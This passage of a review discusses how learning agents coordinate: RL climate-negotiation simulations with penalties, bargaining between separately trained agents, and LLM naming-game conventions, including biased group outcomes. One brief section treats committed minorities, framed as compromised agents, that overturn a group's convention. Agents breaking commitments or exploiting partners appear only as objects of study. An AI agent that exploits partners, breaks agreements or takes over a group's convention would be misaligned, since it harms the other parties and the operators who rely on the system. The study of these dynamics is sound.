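| High | −210.33 to −206.01 | −190.83 | 1.488–1.534°C | 1.442°C |

The learned policies did worse than equal effort at every damage level, and the gap was widest when damage was high. At medium and high damage, even the best-off agent in any run did worse than it would have under equal effort, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At medium damage, for example, it earned −21.94 instead of −21.78. At low damage, the best-off agent did slightly better, with −12.38 instead of −12.40, but the group as a whole still did worse.

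The study concludes that non-binding agreements do little to overcome free riding, but its comparison supports only the conclusion that they were not enough. Testing whether they helped at all would require training the same agents without the negotiation stages, and the study does not report such runs. Non-binding pledges did help the people in Tavoni's experiment, but in that game each player could gain by giving if the others gave too. Those people also knew what a promise was, whereas a reinforcement learner begins with no reason to connect an offer of 0.5 with what its sender will do later.

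### What one agent gains by cutting back

To see why the agents moved away from equal effort, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues used a unilateral-deviation test. They reduced one agent's mitigation from the equal-effort level and left the other three unchanged. The shares of mitigation they report suggest that the reduction was about a third.

| Climate damage | Gain to the agent that cuts back | Loss to each of the others |
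|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.29 | 0.41 |

In all three cases, an agent gains by cutting back, so the equal-effort plan is not an equilibrium. The gains are at most about 1 per cent of the agent's total reward, but policy-gradient learning can follow a small advantage if it is consistent.

The other agents do not react in this test. In a repeated game they could respond to a cut by making cuts of their own, and then the first agent might not benefit from cutting back. These learners could in principle discover a strategy like grim, because their networks have memory, they can observe one another's emissions, and they give next year's reward 99.9 per cent of the weight of this year's. But they can also observe what year it is, and so when the game will end, and threats deter little near the end. The results give no sign that they learned to punish.

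The test also does not show that the learned policies are an equilibrium, since it starts from equal effort rather than from where training ended. The uneven results give some reason to doubt that they are. Across the medium-damage runs, an agent's share of total mitigation ranged from 13 to 46 per cent, although all the agents were identical. Costs rise with the square of effort, so a little more effort costs a hard-working agent more than an idle one, but brings each the same benefit from the cooler climate. If agents could choose any level of effort, had equal protection against damage and made no threats, they would therefore all choose the same effort in equilibrium. With only three levels to choose from, an uneven split might still be stable, but training may also have stopped too early.

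### How penalties changed the agreements

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues then penalized agents whenever their methane effort fell below what they had agreed. They tested three penalty sizes at medium climate damage, again with three runs each. The rewards below exclude the penalties.

| Penalty | Collective reward | Peak warming | Average accepted commitment | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
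| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539–1.560°C | – | – |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470–1.483°C | 0.11–0.68 | 5–15 of 69 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467–1.473°C | 0.19–0.83 | None |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467–1.476°C | 0.00–0.32 | None |

Even the low penalty raised the collective reward above −87.12, the reward for equal effort. All three runs with this penalty did better than all three without one. If the penalty had no effect, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 20. The agents may still have fallen short of full cooperation, because equal effort is a simple fixed plan and not the best one possible.

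A small penalty was probably enough because agents had little to gain by breaking their commitments. The group lost between 0.05 and 0.15 for its 5 to 15 violations, or about 0.01 each. An agent that broke a commitment every year would lose roughly 0.7 over the whole game, far more than the 0.09 that an agent gained by cutting back in the deviation test. The agents learned to keep most of their commitments in this setting, but they learned from a penalty that the program deducts automatically, so no agent has to impose it or give up reward to do so.

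The medium penalty eliminated violations, and the high penalty made agents avoid ambitious commitments. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between enforcement and participation. One-shot analysis does not obviously predict this trade-off, because an agent certain to keep its commitments would have no reason to care how large the penalty was. In the final policies, no agent incurred a penalty at either level.

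The training process may explain this, because agents make many random choices while they learn. By hand calculation, if every agent in a group chose at random at every stage, each would fall short of its commitments in about 53 per cent of years. If each lapse greatly reduces an agent's reward, the agents may learn to stop promising and accepting before they learn to comply. Real governments would face the same trade-off only to the extent that they expect to miss their targets by accident.

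The difference between the medium and high penalties could also be due to chance. The best run with a high penalty scored −85.71, close to the −85.57 of the worst run with a medium one. Peak warming was almost the same under both, although the agents committed to much less under the high penalty. The lower reward under the high penalty must therefore have come mostly from something other than a hotter peak, perhaps a more expensive mix of measures. The similar warming also means that the agents were cutting emissions for reasons other than the commitments they had accepted.

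Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present their work as a way to compare rules for agreements, not as a prediction of what countries would do. They point out that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity, whereas their simulation relies on a central penalty.

### Whether training ended at an equilibrium

In studies of this kind, convergence usually means only that training had stopped changing the agents' policies, as Rawat observes of economic simulations in general. Policies can stop changing even when one agent could still gain by doing something quite different that it never tried. Rawat adds that Zhang, Williams and colleagues leave open what kind of equilibrium, if any, their regions reach.

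Lassen and colleagues showed that using a faster imitation of the original climate model did not distort their results. When they replayed the agents' emissions through the original model, it ranked the outcomes almost exactly as the imitation did, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. With four agents, training on either model also led to the same policies. These checks do not show whether an agent could have gained by changing its policy.

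A more direct test is to freeze every policy but one and retrain the remaining agent from scratch. If it finds a policy that earns much more, the original set was not an equilibrium. Finding nothing better is only weak evidence of equilibrium, since the retrained agent may have missed a better policy too. Rawat describes how Curry and colleagues used this method on a simulated economy with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government. The method would suit the four-agent climate game well, but Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report only the deviation from equal effort. Wozny and colleagues acknowledge that they did no robustness testing and suggest checking whether a club survives when its largest members defect.

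The number of training runs matters because chance in the starting weights and early actions can decide which equilibrium a group learns. Three runs per setting are few. If training led to a bad equilibrium one time in five, three runs would miss it about half the time. Wozny and colleagues evaluated the club with defection 40 times to study who bore the costs, and found that regions with carbon-intensive economies paid far more. But repeatedly evaluating trained regions does not show what retraining them would produce.

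More runs would not show whether the agents fail with unfamiliar partners. The agents in a run learn alongside the same partners throughout, so they can adapt to one another's habits in ways that would not work with anyone else. In RICE-N, all the regions even share one network, so each learns by negotiating with copies of itself, which is not how governments prepare for a summit.

The uneven effort in the four-agent game suggests how cooperation could fail among agents trained in separate groups. In a group that has trained together, one agent may do most of the work while the others learn to rely on it. If one idle agent from each of four such groups were placed in a new group, each might rely on a partner that was no longer there. Neither Lassen and colleagues nor Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report a cross-play test, in which separately trained agents play together.

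## Agents trained separately that prefer different standards

The regions in RICE-N and the agents in the four-country game only met partners they had trained with. Two companies whose agents deal with each other would lack this advantage, because each would train its agent privately. Suppose two developers, Row and Column, gain nothing unless their agents adopt the same standard, A or B, but each developer gains more from a different one.

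| | Column's agent adopts A | Column's agent adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Row's agent adopts A | 4, 1 (E) | 0, 0 |
| Row's agent adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 (E) |

As in the earlier game with two formats, both matches are strict equilibria and Pareto-optimal. Risk dominance doesn't settle the choice either, because the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 4 at both equilibria.

### Which standard is fair

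A welfare function ranks outcomes for the whole group, so the developers might hope that one would determine which option to choose. The last option in this table is a coin toss that both agents can see, with A on heads and B on tails. Its expected payoffs are 3 for Row and 1.5 for Column.

| Welfare function | A | B | Fair coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A |
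| Lowest payoff (egalitarian) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Product of payoffs (Nash) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Fair coin |

If the coin selects A with probability q, the product is (2 + 2q)(2 − q), which is highest when the coin is fair (q = 1/2). The fair coin is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it gives each developer the same share, three quarters, of its best possible payoff.

Two of these choices depend on the units of measurement. If Column counts its gains in a unit a third as large, the payoffs become (4, 3) for A and (2, 6) for B. The sum is then higher for B, and the lowest payoff is higher for A. The product is still highest with a fair coin, but that result depends on what each side gets if they fail to agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers have to specify this fallback and usually leave it implicit. If Row could still earn 1 after a mismatch,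 the product of the gains over the fallback would be highest with a coin that gives A three quarters of the time.

### Which standard the agents would reach

Row's agent does better with A if it thinks Column's agent will adopt A with a probability above 1/3. For Column's agent, the probability that Row's agent adopts A must be above 2/3, because Column's agent gains less from A than from B. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent randomises so that the other does equally well with either standard. Row's agent adopts A two thirds of the time and Column's agent one third. They then choose different standards in five rounds out of nine, and Row's agent earns 1.33 on average and Column's 0.67. Each does worse than if both had adopted the standard it likes less.

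| Row's belief that Column will adopt A | Column's belief that Row will adopt A | First round |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | Above 2/3 | Both adopt A |
| Below 1/3 | Below 2/3 | Both adopt B |
| Above 1/3 | Below 2/3 | Mismatch, each on its own favourite |
| Below 1/3 | Above 2/3 | Mismatch, each on the other's favourite |

Under fictitious play, agents that choose the same standard keep choosing it, while agents that choose different standards both revise their beliefs about each other. If their starting beliefs carry equal weight, the agents settle on A when the probabilities they initially assign to the other choosing A add up to more than 1, and on B when they add up to less than 1.

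When the sum is 1, or very close to it, they may never match. This happens if each agent starts out certain that its partner will use the agent's own favourite. If each belief has as much weight as ten rounds of experience, both agents hold out for 21 rounds, switch together in round 22, and switch back together in round 23. They never match in later rounds either. If one belief has less weight, the agent that holds it gives in first, so the more stubborn agent gets its favourite. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of a game with the same structure. Two agents that always played a best reply stuck to their own favourites and earned nothing, but learning agents gave way to such a partner.

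Agents that train together avoid this deadlock, but the standard they settle on can depend on how their rewards are scaled. Suppose two policy-gradient learners start out equally likely to choose A or B and learn at the same rate. Row's agent gains 1 on average by adopting A, while Column's gains 0.5 by adopting B, so Row's agent changes its policy faster and the pair settles on A. If the programmers multiply Column's rewards by three, which doesn't change its preferences, the pair settles on B instead. Two laboratories could therefore train agents on the same game, scale the rewards differently, and produce agents with incompatible standards.

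### What makes the disagreement normative

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, seem to have given the first clear statement of this problem in machine learning. The payoffs above are theirs. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. Most earlier research on learning to cooperate used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. (Games in which everyone is indifferent between the standards also have several good equilibria, but nobody has a reason to hold out for one.)

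Some bargaining problems have a natural solution. If the possible payoffs are (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss gives both players the same expected payoff without reducing the total, so any impartial welfare function accepts it. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs doesn't change its value. Impartiality also rules out some demands in asymmetric games. For example, the second player can't justify (1, 11) over (15, 10) on any impartial principle, because (1, 11) has a lower total, a lower minimum and greater inequality.

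A reasonable principle supports each standard in the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2). Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have trained their agents on conflicting welfare functions. This can happen without greed on either side, since one developer may sincerely want to create the most value and the other to protect whoever gets least.

### Two learners designed to cooperate

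To see whether existing methods could cope, Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms that were already known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. Unlike an ordinary learner, which they call naive, a LOLA agent takes into account that its partner is learning too:

1. It works out how a small change in its own policy, θ₁, would affect its expected reward, V₁.
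2. It predicts how the partner will update its policy, θ₂, assuming that the partner is a naive learner with expected reward V₂.
3. It works out how its own change would alter that update, and what the difference would be worth to it.
4. It adjusts its policy to take advantage of both effects.

If each policy has a single parameter, the adjustment is

δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)],

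where δ is the agent's own step size and η is the one it expects of its partner. A naive learner uses only the first term in the square brackets.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA agents had learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so a naive learner would have scored higher by switching to LOLA, whichever kind of partner it had.

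In the game of two standards, the same foresight gives each agent a reason to hold out for the standard it prefers. In a hand calculation for a single round, with each agent equally likely to choose either standard, the extra term pushes Row's agent towards A and Column's towards B equally strongly, because each is trying to influence what the other learns. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction to the method, calls this kind of behaviour arrogant because LOLA agents expect to shape their partners' learning without having to adapt in return.

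The other algorithm extends tit-for-tat to games where cooperating takes a long series of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

1. During training, the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish one.
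2. It starts by cooperating. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and adds this to a running account.
3. If the account passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. It then clears the account and cooperates again.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the algorithm in the coin game, where two players move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for each coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Tit-for-tat agents scored 63 on average when paired with each other, compared with 68 for pairs that always cooperated and 2 for selfish pairs. A partner scored 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting when paired with a tit-for-tat agent, but 41 points less when paired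 with an agent that always cooperated.

Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledged that players may also have to agree on how to split the gains from cooperation, but did not address this problem. Their algorithm does not solve it in the game of two standards. If Row's agent expects both to adopt A and Column's agent keeps adopting B, Column's agent gets 0 instead of 1. Because Column's agent gains nothing by departing from the plan, Row's agent never punishes it and keeps adopting A.

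### How the agents did with unfamiliar partners

Stastny and colleagues modified the tit-for-tat algorithm so that the cooperative policy could maximise any welfare function. They used the sum of the players' rewards and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the coin game, a repeated version of the game of two standards, and a new asymmetric coin game.

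In the asymmetric coin game, two players can take a cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and the coin is worth more to one player than to the other. Each player can also take disagreement coins of its own colour without the other's help. The players' total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin. An inequity-averse agent would sometimes let the player who benefits less take a disagreement coin.

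The researchers tested agents with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with separately trained partners (cross-play). In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original coin game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than jointly trained agents, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

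The table gives the cross-play results for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric coin game. A score of 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed. "Either" refers to flexible agents, which can use both functions.

| First player's welfare function | Second player: sum | Second player: inequity-averse | Second player: either |
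|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with conflicting welfare functions scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when the roles were reversed, probably because they clash only if each has the function that favours its own side. If the player who gains more from the cooperation coin wants equality and the other wants the highest total, each will accept less than its partner would give it. Normative disagreement is therefore most damaging when each side's principles favour its own interests, as they often do in real negotiations.

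Agents can also misread a disagreement as cheating. In the asymmetric coin game, a tit-for-tat agent sometimes punished its partner for taking coins that the partner's own welfare function allowed. The punishment was harsher than in the original algorithm because Stastny and colleagues had replaced its selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's reward.

LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but different training runs in the repeated game of standards settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to cooperate when paired. Agents from two developers could therefore fail in this way even if both developers used the same algorithm and had no opinion about fairness.

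The experiments are better evidence of what happens when agents have learned conflicting norms than of how often that would occur. In the repeated game of standards, some tit-for-tat agents trained on the sum of payoffs learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. In the asymmetric coin game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", but pairs with different labels did not clash much more than pairs with the same label.

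### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies as a remedy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version of tit-for-tat, an agent has a set of welfare functions instead of one, and starts with any of them. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of these functions.

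This restored most of the lost cooperation. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when only the second player was flexible, and to 0.91 when only the first player was or both were. In the repeated game of standards, agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common.

Random choice works well in the game of standards. If at least one agent picks again at random after each mismatch, the two agents have an even chance of matching in each round, so they lose only one round on average. If both agents do this, they settle on A half the time and B half the time. Apart from the lost round, their expected payoffs are then the same as with the fair coin, even though they have no shared coin.

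But a flexible agent always ends up with the standard of a partner that never changes its own. The developers therefore have to decide how flexible to make their agents, and that decision is itself a game. The payoffs here do not include the lost round.

| | Column's agent is flexible | Column's agent insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| Row's agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 (E) |
| Row's agent insists on A | 4, 1 (E) | 0, 0 |

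This is a game of Chicken, but it improves on the original game. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer insists with probability 1/3, so talks fail one time in nine instead of five in nine.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no algorithm could remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose Row's policy is part of an equilibrium at A and Column's is part of one at B. Row must then be unable to earn more than 2 against Column's policy, or Row would depart from B. Likewise, Column must be unable to earn more than 1 against Row's policy. Two agents that always match and share the rounds equally earn 3 and 1.5, which exceed these limits, so at least one of them must be open to exploitation.

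### What later work adds

When Hammond and colleagues reviewed the field in February 2025, nobody had successfully applied methods like LOLA to agents based on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) did so eight months later, but the method helped the shaper more than it helped the pair. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection gave each player 1 point a round, the shaper's opponent got only 0.1. An agent with this skill would probably use it to impose its developer's standard. A newer method called Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies, builds in some reciprocity. After a period in which an agent has done better than expected, the method makes it favour actions that help the others, and after a period in which it has done worse, actions that hurt them.

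Language models can also do badly in these games without any special training. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did poorly against a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple remedy in which the model predicts its partner's move before choosing its own.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives theoretical support for this remedy. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, agents that predict the next move and respond to it eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. With two standards, however, that equilibrium could be both agents choosing A, both choosing B, or the mixed equilibrium, in which most rounds end in a mismatch. One condition is that each agent initially assigns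 some probability to the strategy its partner is actually using. The two agents that kept switching together do not meet this condition, because neither considers that the other might be switching too. Kang's experiments paired one model with copies of itself, so they do not test agents from different developers.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between generations of models, which would make such a test worthwhile. The closest experiment is in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), where GPT-oss-120B played against the recorded choices of people. Each side assigned disks on a board to one player or the other, and both were penalized for every disk on which they disagreed. The model did about as well as a cooperative player would have. This result may depend on the model's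 instructions, since *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that coordination in a similar game fell sharply when researchers told models to be selfish.

Letting the agents talk does not reliably solve the problem. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that agents based on Llama 4 playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better without communication, especially in one-shot games. The researchers ran fewer trials of this game than planned, so the difference may not be reliable. It fits the earlier point that an announcement produces agreement only if the listener has no reason to prefer something else.

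### Agreements between the developers

Developers could instead make an agreement before their agents meet. This may be difficult if each expects its own standard to win, because Row will then reject anything worth less than 4 and Column anything worth less than 2. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that avoid this obstacle. Such an agreement replaces every possible outcome with one at least as good for both sides and keeps the incentives the same. The agents then have no reason to play differently, and the developers do not need to agree on what would have happened otherwise.

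In one version, players can promise to destroy part of their own gains, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a theorem that rules this out for the game of standards, because A and B are both Pareto-optimal. By hand calculation, payments between the developers would work. If the agents match on B, the developers adopt A anyway and Row pays 1 to Column, leaving Row with 3 and Column with 2. If the agents match on A, the payoffs stay at 4 and 1. To preserve the agents' incentives, a mismatch must give Row 2 and Column 0, which the developers can arrange by adopting A some of the time and settling the difference in money. Each of Row's payoffs is then half its old value plus 2, and Column's are unchanged.

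The agreement doesn't change Column's payoff, so Column would probably ask for a share of Row's gain. But if the agents would have matched on A anyway, giving up any share would leave Row worse off than without the agreement, and the parties would be bargaining again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a different approach, in which AI systems base their decisions on each other's inner workings.

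No published study appears to have trained agents on a real technical or safety standard, or to have tested whether separately trained agents can negotiate one. Researchers have used payoff tables and small grid worlds, such as the one in *VS-Bench* (2025), where two players score only if they meet on a block of the same colour and each earns more on its own colour. Real standards may work differently, because engineers can often build a converter between two formats so that a mismatch is not a complete loss. If a converter let mismatched agents earn 1.5 each, Column's agent would do better with B whatever Row's did, and B would be the only equilibrium. The agents would no longer have to choose between equilibria, but their developers would earn 4 between them instead of the 5 that A offers.

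## Language-model agents forming a common convention

The simplest standards problem removes the conflict in the game of two standards, where each developer had a different favourite. Suppose 24 agents must each pick one of ten letters, and each is rewarded only for picking the same letter as its partner. Everyone choosing the same letter is a strict equilibrium, whichever letter it is. These ten equilibria have equal payoffs and equal risk, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can rank them, and which letter wins depends on how the agents learn.

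### The naming game

Researchers use the naming game to study whether language-model agents form a common convention. At each step, a program draws two agents at random, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings, but no agent sees the whole group or earns points for group-wide agreement.

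Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five meetings and described a game between two players, without mentioning a group. The program shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every meeting, so no letter could become the convention because of its position.

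Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so at first each agent loses an average of 35 points per meeting. Groups of 24 agents running on Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet still settled on a single letter by population round 15. Population rounds count meetings relative to the size of the group. Groups running on the older Llama-2-70B took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus, at a similar speed, and so did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

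### Learning from a prompt

The agents in the naming game learned through in-context learning, in which only the prompt changes, here as new meetings replace old ones. The model's weights stay fixed. These are the numbers, set in training, that determine how likely the model is to produce each word after a given text. The reinforcement learners in the simulated climate talks instead learned by changing their weights slightly after each batch of games.

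In-context learning can be much faster. After one match, a Llama-3.1-70B agent repeated the successful name 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

An agent keeps what it learns this way only while the record stays in its prompt. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested groups of ten agents with and without a record of past meetings, using five models and ten nonsense labels. None of the 45 runs without a record ended in consensus. With a record of three or ten meetings, all 90 runs reached consensus at least briefly. Most runs kept it, but only 6 of the 18 runs with Qwen2.5-14B ended in consensus, and those groups did worse with a record of ten meetings than with three.

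An agent that restarts with an empty record has to learn the local convention again. A convention stored in the weights survives a restart but is harder to drop when a partner follows a different one. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned driving models to pull over to opposite sides, and those models had this problem.

### Biased groups of unbiased agents

In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, some letters became the convention far more often than others, though all ten were equally good, and the most frequent ones differed between models. This is partly because some models favour certain letters before any interaction. When the whole alphabet was available, agents overwhelmingly chose A first, and the group always settled on it.

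But groups also favoured one letter when their members had no detectable preference at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama-3.1-70B agent with an empty record chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The preference appeared in how agents reacted to mixed experience. Each row of this table compares two histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped.

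| The agent's first two meetings | Chooses M next | Chooses Q next, with the letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on the other letter, then failed with it | 94% | 84% |
| Failed with this letter, then with the other | 85% | 45% |
| Failed with the other letter, then with this one | 55% | 15% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. Across all the likely histories, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time in their third meeting. More agents then met partners who used M, which gave them further reason to use it. A safety test of one agent with an empty record would not reveal any problem.

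In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with pairs of socially loaded words and varied the group size. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Interaction sometimes reversed a model's preference. Single Llama agents, for example, leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay".

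The result was also more predictable in larger groups. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead the agents to settle on either word. Chance has less effect in a large group, and above a certain size every group that reached consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. The agents start with no history and their ordinary reactions lead them to one equilibrium, whereas in stochastic stability rare errors select the outcome over a very long time.

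The equilibrium a group reaches depends on the underlying model. When the options were "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings. Two companies could therefore let their agents form conventions internally, find no bias in any single agent, and still end up with incompatible standards.

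Agents may not keep the same leanings as groups grow. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the prevailing opinion in groups of 20 to 500 affected the choices of three models. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the models' own bias tended to shrink. If that also holds in the naming game, a large group's initial opinion may matter more than Flint and colleagues' simulations suggest.

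### How many agents it takes to change a convention

A committed minority, meaning agents that always use the alternative, can change a settled convention by repeatedly failing to match the other agents' choices.

As a simple benchmark, suppose each uncommitted agent uses whichever of two letters most of its last five partners used. By hand calculation, a committed minority of about 17 per cent would then switch a large group to its letter, whichever of the two it promoted. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

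Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. The lowest threshold was for Llama-3-70B, where one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough. The highest was for Llama-2-70B, where a majority had to be committed. Groups needed more committed agents to abandon the letter they tended to favour than to abandon the other one, and Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any. For most of the models, the threshold is the smallest share that succeeded within 30 population rounds, so a smaller share might have succeeded with more time.

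In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf repeated the test with twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each group had 24 agents choosing among ten names, and 10 to 40 per cent of the agents were committed.

| Smallest tested minority that won in at least half the runs | Models |
|---|---|
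| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 |
| None up to 40% | Gemma-2, Mistral |
| No convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Not tested | R1-Distill |

In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents converted the other 18 within 162 interactions. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration, so it does not show how long a takeover usually takes. The thresholds show no clear trend with model size within the Qwen3 family, and none falls in the human range, which he puts at 21 to 25 per cent. An operator therefore could not use experiments with people, or with a similar-sized model in the same family, to predict how many compromised agents a system could tolerate.

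### Whether the models are repeating known experiments

Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about coordination games. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the naming-game results might therefore be data leakage, with the models reproducing published findings. When they showed a model the prompt and asked what the prompt resembled, the model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a success, and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that consensus is trivial if agents keep whatever name last produced a match.

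Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that keeping a successful name does not by itself produce group-wide agreement. Different pairs match on different names at first, and the group would stay divided if each agent kept its own. When they asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered that it described one opponent. An agent also cannot work out which letter to choose just from knowing the game. They added that a group following a memorised script should not give up its convention under pressure from a minority, or abandon it spontaneously as Llama-3.1-70B groups did.

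The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, since no published experiment could explain why one model's groups favour M. It is less convincing about the minorities, because tipping points are a well-known published result and a model could have learned that conventions give way to minorities. The wide range of thresholds is better evidence against copying, because a model that reproduced the human experiments should tip near 25 per cent.

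Bin Tareaf's benchmark shows how easily an experimenter can misread the cause of consensus. Ten of his twelve models formed conventions, six of them in 50 interactions, the earliest his rule could detect one. He had kept the full record for five of those six, and in each the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. The agents had nothing to negotiate, and he at first concluded that they were retrieving an answer.

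However, every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same names, so they shared a preference for those names as well as a habit of picking the first item. Qwen2.5-7B depended far more on the order. It reached a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. Even these runs were faster than the standard mathematical naming game, which has no built-in preferences and takes a median of 2,076 interactions.

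The original experiment shuffled its lists from the start, so this flaw does not affect it. Another of Bin Tareaf's tests gives the critics more support. He reports that rewarding mismatches instead of matches did not reverse convention formation, and he counts this as a sign of robustness. But agents that followed their payoffs should have stopped matching, so the result would also be expected from agents following a familiar script.

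Small changes in the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 groups formed one in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's persona and in none when a table gave the same information. Llama-3.1-8B agents always formed a convention when told to be self-interested, but never without that instruction.

### How networks and memory keep groups divided

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Software agents more often deal with a few regular partners, so several conventions can coexist. If a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, an agent with two partners using P and one using X averages 50 points a meeting with P and zero with X, so it keeps P. When every agent shares its name with at least two of its three partners, each would lose by switching alone, and the divided network is a strict equilibrium. In Ellison's ring, the risk-dominant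 format could spread across the border between two conventions, but here no name is risk-dominant.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game 432 times on eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three partners. Four networks were well mixed, with short paths between any two agents. The other four had tighter clusters or longer paths.

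| Network | Meetings remembered | Final meetings that matched | Meetings before the group settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Well mixed | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
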